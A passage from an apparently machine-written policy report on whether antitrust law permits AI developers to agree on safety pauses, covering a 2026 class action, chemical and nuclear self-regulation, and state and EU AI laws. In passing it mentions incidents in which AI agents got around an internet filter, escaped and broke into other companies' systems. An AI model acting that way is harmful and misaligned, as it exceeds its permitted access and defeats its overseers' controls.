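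A court might be suspicious of an agreement to slow down because it could raise developers' profits by restricting competition, as a cartel does. In the invented game between two developers, each earned 5 if both slowed down and 4 if both raced, before counting the harm from a disaster. Developers that feared a disaster and developers that only wanted higher profits could therefore sign the same agreement.

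### Safety as a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ethics rule against competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition generally produces better results, so a court could not exempt an industry because its members thought competition was dangerous.

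The ruling doesn't make every safety agreement illegal. Developers that adopt a common test can argue that it helps customers compare products, which benefits competition. But those that agree to pause would have to argue that competition makes AI dangerous, which is much closer to the engineers' argument.

Felstead, of the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court might treat frontier AI more favourably because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer. A better distinction may be that the engineers banned competitive bidding on all their work, while developers could limit a pause to models that had failed a test for a dangerous capability, though no court has to accept that distinction. One expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026)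 said that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents courts and agencies from offsetting harm to competition with other benefits. Another expert thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation.

A company that wrongly judges an agreement to be legal can owe three times the damage it caused. Suppose a court found that an agreed slowdown had reduced the value of 10 million subscriptions by $1 a month for six months. The loss would be $60 million, and the defendants would owe $180 million. The largest developers could afford that, so years of litigation may deter them more than the damages would. Felstead also mentions state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

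### Which forms of cooperation are riskiest

The ranking below follows from these principles and from the distinctions lawyers have drawn in the debate. Any example could rank higher or lower depending on its details.

| Form of cooperation | Example | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident data | Explaining how agents got around an internet filter | Low | The information is technical, and each company still makes its own decisions about products |
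| Common tests | Running the same simulated attack on a network | Low to moderate | Buyers can compare models, but the designers could choose a test that favours their own |
| Common thresholds | Treating any model that completes the attack as dangerous | Moderate | Each company chooses its response, but the threshold can affect which models reach the market |
| Agreed release conditions | Withholding such models until an auditor approves the safeguards | High | Competitors jointly decide when products can go on sale |
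| An agreed pause | Starting no training run above a stated size for six months | Highest | Competitors directly limit development, which a court could find illegal per se |

Federal policy gives the most support to sharing incident data. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this a useful template for sharing information about AI incidents, model flaws and defences. It warns that discussing release dates, training investment or the pace of innovation comes closer to coordinating business strategy. A company could therefore tell a rival how its agents escaped, but it should be careful about disclosing that the escape will delay its next model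 by two months.

Common thresholds are harder to classify because they can serve both safety and commercial interests. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a threshold influences whether a competitor's model passes. The shared cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues proposed would be easier to defend if outsiders set it and any developer could take the test. The companies could also let each developer decide what to do after crossing it, but the threshold would then be less useful for joint action.

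The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on how it is arranged. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it and notifies the others, which then stop work on similar models until defined safety conditions are met. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is low, but developers have little assurance that their rivals will stop too. A contract that requires them all to stop gives more assurance but could be illegal per se. As a compromise, each company could contract separately with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

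METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI under separate arrangements. The antitrust risk is small while neither company's duties depend on what METR finds at the other. The risk would grow if each had to slow down once METR confirmed that the other had done so, but that link between their duties is what would make METR's work useful in an assurance game. OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity would also raise antitrust risk if companies agreed to adopt them, because the limits would cap how capable each company's models could become.

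### The protections available

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some antitrust protection to companies that do research together. Courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and a venture that has notified the government owes only actual damages if it loses. In the subscription example, that would reduce the damages from $180 million to $60 million. Two developers might use the Act to build a better monitor for AI agents. But Holland & Knight describes the protection for pacing agreements as only partial. The Act was meant for joint work, and a pause is an agreement not to do certain work.

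Developers lack general guidance on collaboration between competitors because the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024. AI Central reports that the agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still under way in July. ICLE, a research group, suggested protecting research collaborations below a 25% market share, which would probably not cover a collaboration among all the largest frontier developers.

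A company can also ask the FTC for an advisory opinion or the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. Either would suit a defined project such as a shared cyber test. According to Mondaq, such guidance governs only how the agencies use their own discretion. A court might find it persuasive, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

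Amodei suggested in September that the government could mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Having officials present would make it harder to use safety talks to fix prices, but their approval wouldn't by itself give developers immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices and gone along with it. The Supreme Court replied that only approval in the form Congress had specified would have protected them. The president's support for the White House Accord would therefore be a weak defence for a joint slowdown. This matters little so far because the Accord covers how each company supervises its own models.

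Only Congress can create a new exemption. The agencies can explain how they interpret an existing one, as the FTC did for workers' organizations in January 2025, but Mondaq notes that they can't create a new one that way. If the administration issued Amodei's requested "narrow waiver" without new legislation, federal officials could promise not to sue, but they couldn't stop a subscriber from suing.

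Congress could instead require developers to stop when their models cross stated thresholds. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a binding law aren't conspiring with one another. It would also do more for safety than an exemption, which lets willing companies cooperate but leaves a careless rival free to continue. But he thinks such a law is the least likely solution in the near term.

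An American exemption wouldn't apply in Europe, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, including by limiting technical development. Article 101 allows an exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. Developers would have to show that a safety pause met these conditions. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a senior European Commission official said in March that regulators can act on concerted practices or exchanges of information without proving a formal agreement. The official was discussing pricing algorithms, but the same rule would probably apply to developers that coordinate through public statements or private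 talks.

### The September 2026 lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company that makes Grok. They filed the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in federal court in northern California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying subscribers. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable.

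The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs say the companies coordinated mainly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each responded favourably to Amodei's essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) adds that the plaintiffs trace the alleged pact to the employees' July letter, which described the pressure not to slow down alone.

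The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. The plaintiffs can therefore take the danger seriously and still say the companies chose an illegal remedy.

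The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. The essay set no maximum pace, and an executive can praise a proposal without promising to carry it out. Harm is also hard to show, since Anthropic and Google announced new models within three weeks of the essay. Anthropic's later six-week delay gives the plaintiffs something more definite to point to, but they would need evidence that it resulted from a deal with rivals and not from the company's own security concerns.

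Stan reports that the complaint includes remarks about antitrust by Amodei and Altman. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before starting. A plaintiff could use these remarks to argue that the companies knew about the legal risk and went ahead anyway. Executives now have a reason to say less about pacing in public, even though public statements are one of the few ways they can reassure their rivals.

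SpaceXAI asked to separate itself from the case and tried to invoke arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let the company separate itself (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling did not decide whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

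The four companies being sued for allegedly agreeing to slow down also face a lawsuit for continuing to develop advanced AI. On 12 November, a group of nonprofits sued them and Meta in a California state court, asking it to freeze that development. The nonprofits argue that the companies have no realistic way to prevent the catastrophes their own executives predict, as Atkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*.

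### Whether developers need an exemption

Felstead argues that legal uncertainty deters useful cooperation even where a company might eventually win in court. Anthropic has also said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine how developers can collaborate on safety standards. But OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he saw no need for the three companies to get a waiver to talk about safety. He compared the work to airlines helping one another avoid accidents.

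These views are compatible because Lehane was talking about safety discussions, while Felstead is mainly concerned with a binding pause. The law hasn't stopped rivals from holding weeks of talks, but that doesn't mean they could lawfully agree to delay their next models.

Critics see a commercial motive in the request for a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse" and favours structured safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller makes the milder argument that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

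Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies can deliver safe products without coordinating and that the law already permits legitimate work on safety. That is a good answer for a defect in one company's model, but it doesn't address attackers who switch to a careless rival's. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, thought existing laws could deal with dangerous products, which would mean relying on courts and regulators to stop the careless rival.

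The current administration has been sceptical of an exemption but open to discussion. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April, before the dispute over pacing, that he was open to "creative solutions" as long as his team could stop unlawful collaboration. On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption.

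Two days later, Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, said the department was considering an update to the 2014 cybersecurity guidance. He offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern and said none had requested a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. This is weak evidence that the companies had no real legal problem, because Amodei's essay had been published only five days earlier.

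*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption went well beyond the narrow waiver for safety conversations that Amodei had described. *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS) reported that some lawmakers were already questioning the narrower idea. The Justice Department's next guidance on AI, on 3 December, covered how companies should comply with existing law. In it, the department said it would not be a "general regulator" of AI, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026).

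Most of the antitrust experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. Companies could find out how much the law deters them by submitting a precise plan to the Justice Department and requesting a business review letter. If the department approved a common test but rejected a joint limit on training, developers would at least know which kinds of agreement federal officials accepted. They would first have to agree on a plan precise enough to submit, and by early December they had not done so for pacing.

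### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

Ferguson accused AI companies of "asking for barriers to entry" that would protect their position. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint about rules written by a small group of companies "behind an antitrust waiver". Both worried about who would write the rules and what they would require.

The newsletter AI Central applies this objection to the White House Accord. The six signatories already had safety teams, outside evaluations and some board oversight. If Congress turned the Accord into law, they would have helped write rules they could already meet, while smaller companies and developers of open-weight models would have to build the same systems from scratch. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 20% for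 one with $100 million.

Legislators can reduce this burden by applying the rules only to models with dangerous capabilities, so that a small company with an ordinary product pays little or nothing. They shouldn't exempt a small company whose model can help someone make a biological weapon, because attackers would switch to it. The government could instead pay for some of the tests. AI Central reports that a Commerce Department institute has completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models.

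The critics have commercial interests too. Cohere competes with the companies it criticizes and could gain from lighter rules. A rule can help incumbents and also prevent a disaster, so its proponents' motives don't show whether it is needed. But those motives are a good reason to let independent experts, smaller developers and the public influence the rule's details.

The cartel objection is harder to answer, because even sincere developers might profit from competing less. Ties between the companies could also make regulators more suspicious. Microsoft, for example, develops its own models and owns about 27% of OpenAI. As a safeguard, the agreement could require developers to spend on safety research whatever they saved during a pause, so that pausing didn't increase their profits. It could also let new competitors join on equal terms and set a date for the agreement to end. These terms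 would make the agreement much less attractive to a cartel, but a court could still reject it under *Professional Engineers* if its justification was that competition had become too dangerous.

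## What voluntary codes achieved in the chemical and nuclear industries

Competitors have agreed on safety rules before, in industries where one company's accident could hurt all the others. American chemical companies adopted the Responsible Care code, which did little in its first years to cut their pollution. American nuclear operators set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which seems to have worked much better. Frontier AI developers share some of the conditions that helped INPO, but they have no regulator comparable to the nuclear industry's, and they compete much harder over their products.

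### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation, as King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. According to industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant told one company from another, so a company that cleaned up alone could expect little credit.

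The chemical industry's Responsible Care program began in Canada in 1985. The American trade association adopted it in 1989 and required every member to take part. Its six codes listed more than 100 practices but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but specified no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Frontier safety frameworks have a similar weakness, since each developer chooses its own thresholds.

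Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check their assessments. The association could expel a company but had never done so for breaking the code, partly because antitrust rules often limit how competitors can punish one another. One of its board members described this approach as gentle, with no threat of force behind it.

King and Lenox tested whether the code worked by following 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. American plants above a certain size had to report their toxic emissions to a government database. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with others of its kind:

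relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the plant's size and sector

Members of Responsible Care did not improve on this measure any faster than non-members. King and Lenox's main estimates suggest that members improved slightly more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, a method that depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that the code didn't speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed it.

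Over the same period, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. But after 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2, so the industry-wide fall does not show that the code worked. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have led campaigners to concentrate on companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may simply have reported their emissions more fully.

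### Why members could do so little

King and Lenox's explanation is that members could benefit from the code without doing the work. Suppose a company spends $1 million on cleaner equipment, and the improvement in the industry's reputation is worth $10 million, shared equally among 160 members. The company gets back only $62,500. If all 160 companies did the same, each would gain $10 million for its $1 million, but any one company would do better still by leaving the spending to the others.

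King and Lenox found that companies with high emissions for their sector were more likely to have adopted the code, perhaps because membership made them look like everyone else. Members also shared a reputation, which they could protect by changing public opinion without changing what their plants released.

Estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that membership in the chemical industry's voluntary code prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on the method, but raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, a voluntary code works best where it helps companies do something that already benefits them.

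The trade association later replaced the codes and added outside checks, as the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported. Third-party certification became mandatory in 2005, which should have made free-riding harder. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect of certification on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

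Certification may have had some effect, but these results are a reason for caution about the White House Accord, which requires AI developers to hire outside auditors. An auditor can confirm that a company has procedures for managing a risk without showing that the risk has fallen. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for similar plants outside the programme, nobody can tell how much of that reduction is due to the code.

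### How nuclear operators policed one another

In March 1979, part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards, as well as obey stricter government rules. Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and every company licensed to run an American nuclear power plant has belonged to it ever since.

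*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's early and influential book on INPO, describes the result as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the operators' shared fear that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. INPO was able to use this fear with the help of inspectors who knew the work, pressure from other chief executives, insurance, and a government regulator.

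INPO's inspections are much more thorough than Responsible Care's self-assessments were. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. At that time, INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other operators for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more on preparation and review. Visiting engineers knew where to look for problems and took useful ideas back to their own companies.

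INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant that the plant had to shut down. About 40% of sites had a 1, only 10% to 15% had a 3 or a 4, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the operators' chief executives and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting.

Poor evaluations also cost operators money. INPO writes in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) that it shares its evaluations with the industry's collective insurer and that they affect what members pay. Devanney, a blogger who is hostile to the government regulator, argues that an operator could hardly get insurance without belonging to INPO. He also says the Price-Anderson Act gives each operator a direct financial interest in the others' safety, because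 it makes them share the cost of a major accident.

If an operator ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive contacts the operator's chief executive, then its board, and finally INPO can suspend its membership. INPO also has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can order a plant to close. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly, but if it discovers an operator has broken federal rules, it makes sure the NRC finds out. By 2000, according to King and Lenox, INPO had twice revealed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

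INPO and the NRC each make up for something the other lacks. Government agencies struggle to hire enough people who know how to run a reactor, but INPO can borrow them from its members. INPO has no legal power to close a plant, so it depends on the NRC to deal with an operator that resists pressure from its peers.

### What INPO's record can show

INPO reports that the median American plant can now produce more than 93% of its maximum output over time, and that radiation doses and workplace accidents are near record lows. But emergency reactor shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years at record lows. The industry also wants to halve the 2021 number of significant events caused by equipment, operations, maintenance and engineering, which INPO says is "proving to be challenging".

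These figures on INPO's work come from INPO itself, and it may deserve only part of the credit. The NRC also changed its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained decades of experience, and some of the worst plants may have closed. Plants earn more when they run without interruption, so their owners had reason to make them reliable even without INPO.

These causes are hard to separate because every nuclear operator in the United States joined INPO. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, but no such comparison is possible for INPO. The evidence about what caused INPO's success is therefore weaker, although INPO was the more successful of the two codes.

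INPO may have reduced the number of serious failures, but it didn't eliminate them. In autumn 2001, NRC inspectors worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an order to shut it down. Senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. The following February, workers found that leaking fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO's inspections nor the NRC's had prevented it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, counted 14 special NRC inspections in 2010 after troubling events, equipment problems or security failures.

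### When voluntary action replaces a law

METR and Karnofsky hoped that voluntary commitments would prepare the way for regulation, but companies may adopt them to prevent it. Basta, writing in a chemical trade magazine, mentions the view that Responsible Care began as a way to avoid a mass of new rules after Bhopal.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out the economic theory in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily, and the public then decides whether to campaign for a law, which takes time and money. Companies can prevent a campaign by cleaning up just enough that the public no longer finds it worthwhile. The paper also found that toxic emissions fell faster where conservation groups had more members, which suggests that companies do more when the threat of regulation is greater.

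Suppose a law would be worth $10 million to the public, and a campaign for it would cost $4 million and be certain to succeed. The public would gain $6 million overall, so it would do slightly better to accept a voluntary code worth just over $6 million instead of campaigning. The companies would then avoid the stricter law.

The companies can offer much less if the threat is weaker. If the campaign had only a 50% chance of success, the public could expect to gain $1 million from it (half of $10 million, minus the $4 million cost), so a code worth slightly more than that would prevent it. The same code would be enough if the campaign were certain to succeed but cost $9 million. In both cases, the code leaves the public slightly better off than a campaign would, but provides only a small part of what the law would.

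Both sides gain only if the public judges the danger correctly and the companies keep their promises. If people think a law is worth $5 million when it is worth $10 million, they will accept too weak a code in its place. Companies can also weaken a code after the campaign for it ends, and the public then has to pay for a new campaign. Four AI developers weakened or abandoned their promises to pause within about three years of the first safety framework, and Congress had passed no law to replace those promises.

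Among electric utilities, a voluntary code took the place of a law and failed. The oil spill commission describes how the utilities opposed regulation of the toxic ash from coal-fired power stations and offered a voluntary plan instead. The federal environmental agency backed off regulating the ash. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

According to Quality Digest, a trade magazine, 87% of the Responsible Care programme went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did in 2002, because regulation had caught up. This shows that a voluntary code and stricter law can develop side by side, though not that the code inspired the new rules.

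The theory also fits AI developers imperfectly because it treats companies as sharing an interest in avoiding regulation. A developer that already pays for safeguards may want a law that makes its rivals pay for them too. Anthropic has asked for such laws, so its commitments are probably not just attempts to prevent them. A developer that spends less on safety has more to gain from using the industry's voluntary promises as an argument against regulation.

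### How far frontier AI meets the same conditions

AI developers share a reputation to some extent, since a catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring regulation for all of them. But developers also advertise themselves as safer than their rivals, so a competitor's minor scandal can help them. Their dependence on one another also varies by country. Every American nuclear operator needed permission from the same government, whereas a Chinese AI developer can keep operating after an accident turns American politicians against AI.

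Free-riding should be less of a problem among frontier AI developers because there are few of them. In the earlier example, a company that spent $1 million got back $62,500 because it shared the benefit with 159 others. If the industry had only five companies, the same company would get back $2 million, more than it spent. INPO has 22 members, more than the 12 companies that had published frontier safety frameworks by the end of 2025. But INPO's members make up the whole industry, because nobody can run a reactor without a licence. Developers that never joined an AI agreement could still release dangerous models, and new companies could enter the market.

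The public can see some AI failures, such as a break-in at another company, but others leave little trace. King and Lenox could check what the chemical industry's code had achieved only because the law required plants to report their emissions. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. No equivalent database records how often a model gives useful help to someone planning a biological attack, so a code that did nothing about that danger might look successful for years.

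Inspectors have begun to get access to AI developers through evaluators embedded at Anthropic and, to a lesser degree, OpenAI. Developers couldn't easily copy INPO's practice of borrowing engineers from other members, because those engineers would learn how to improve their own companies' competing models. An independent group such as METR avoids that problem. It could also grade each company and share the grades privately with all the chief executives, but the companies would first have to agree on what earns a good grade. INPO assesses plants against detailed criteria in 15 areas, while AI developers still disagree about where to set their thresholds. Inspections would also have to happen much more often than every two years, because a single developer can finish several new models within months.

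Insurance could add financial pressure, as it does for nuclear plants. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favours a specialized insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insures. Each developer would then lose money if another caused a disaster. He doubts that such an insurer will emerge unless the government requires developers to buy this kind of cover. The insurer would also have trouble setting prices, because there has been no AI catastrophe from which to estimate how likely one is or what it would cost.

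The comparison with AI is weakest on regulation. AI developers in the United States don't need a licence that an agency could withdraw, and most of the laws passed so far require them to write and follow their own frameworks. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, which draws on King's research, lists outside pressure, from either campaigners or the threat of government regulation, as a feature of effective programmes. An AI inspectorate that found a dangerous model could tell the press or persuade other companies to complain, but a determined developer could ignore both. Davis-Besse also shows that a regulator with the power to close a plant may hesitate because of the cost, and shutting down a leading AI model could cost far more.

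The last difference is what the companies compete over. Government regulation limited competition between nuclear operators when they founded INPO, so an engineer could show another company how to prevent a leak without giving it much of a competitive advantage. Some operators compete today, but they all sell the same electricity, and a safer plant usually produces more of it. AI developers compete to build the most capable model, and the most demanding safety measure under discussion is delaying its development.

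An organization like INPO would therefore suit some AI risks better than others. All developers lose when their agents break into other companies' systems or when thieves steal their model weights, and they could let a common inspector check their defences without falling behind their competitors. Pacing would mean a developer giving up part of its lead, and neither INPO nor Responsible Care ever asked its members to hold back a better product.

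## Voluntary commitments and binding rules

The American nuclear industry's voluntary inspectorate worked partly because a government agency could close a reactor. No American agency licenses AI models, but developers' promises can still affect the law. Legislators can copy a promise into a statute, and regulators can punish a company for breaking its promise. A promise can also delay a law by making it seem unnecessary.

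### Laws that copy the frameworks

Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why Anthropic first supported laws that required only disclosure. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear how the risks would appear or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real dangers. If developers had to disclose their safety procedures and tests, and report serious incidents, legislators could use that evidence to write stricter rules later. Anthropic therefore helped to pass California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, followed by Illinois's SB 315 in early 2026.

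The European Union's AI Act also requires more than disclosure. Companies can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Mainly developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same companies | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
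| Framework | The developer must publish one | The developer must publish one | Companies that follow the Code send one to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where necessary |
| Who sets the thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision |
| Who audits | Nobody has to; the developer explains how it uses outside assessors | Nobody has to; a state office oversees the law | Outside evaluators in many cases; the AI Office can also evaluate models |
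| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

Amodei groups the Illinois law with California's and New York's as transparency legislation.

A company can obey these laws and still choose its own limits. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it lets each developer decide which capabilities create such a risk. One developer could lawfully adopt a framework that promises safeguards once a model triples a novice's chance of making a weapon, and another could lawfully wait until a model raises that chance tenfold.

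The American fines are also small compared with what a developer could save by breaking its commitments. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on serving its models, and 5% of that goes to the classifiers promised in its framework. Switching them off would save $100 million a year. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, though the state could allege several violations. If the company had $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million.

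A law can also lead a company to write two frameworks. thezvi takes Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework as a sign that developers will write one document for the law and another "for real". Anthropic understandably keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) out of the legal document, since a policy full of goals and experiments is a poor basis for fines. But the promises to delay that attracted attention are in the RSP, so breaking one wouldn't automatically break California's law.

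The California law improves on a purely voluntary system in two ways. A large developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. It can still weaken the promises in that framework, but it must publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days.

The European law has more force. Meta declined to sign the Code of Practice in 2025 but still has to meet the Act's duties in some other way. The European Commission can require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. But European officials rely on developers to draft the thresholds first, because they have no agreed measure of their own.

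### When the FTC can enforce a promise

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. For instance, a hospital that chose an AI product partly for its advertised classifiers would have been misled if the developer had switched them off, even if no law required the developer to use them.

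The first case that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings against a company often ends with an order to stop, and the company faces large fines only if it breaks that order. Facebook settled FTC charges in 2012 that it had deceived users about their privacy, and paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating that settlement. A frontier AI developer could train several generations of models in the seven years between the two settlements.

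Vague promises are hard to enforce in this way. A former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks, criticizes the White House Accord in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Agreements with CFIUS must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord mostly records what its signatories "believe" each company "should" do, and the official calls such wording unfalsifiable. The FTC would struggle to prove deception for the same reason. If an executive believed that companies should hire auditors, the statement was true even if their own company never hired one.

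Deception law also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a developer that describes its safeguards precisely can be caught breaking its word and can avoid that risk by saying nothing. Even where no promise was made, the FTC can act against unfair practices, which are those likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. But the agency would have to show that a model was likely to cause such harm, which developers have found hard to establish for biological weapons.

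The FTC's current investigation uses both powers. The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), an ABC News report, describes it as an inquiry into possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. In October, the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and content about privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Investigators could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the day before.

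AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the FTC also planned to demand testimony from METR, the non-profit that examined several of the incidents. METR's findings could give regulators evidence they would struggle to collect themselves. The prospect of such testimony could also make developers more careful about what they let evaluators see, unless a law requires them to give access.

### Whether the Accord delayed a federal law

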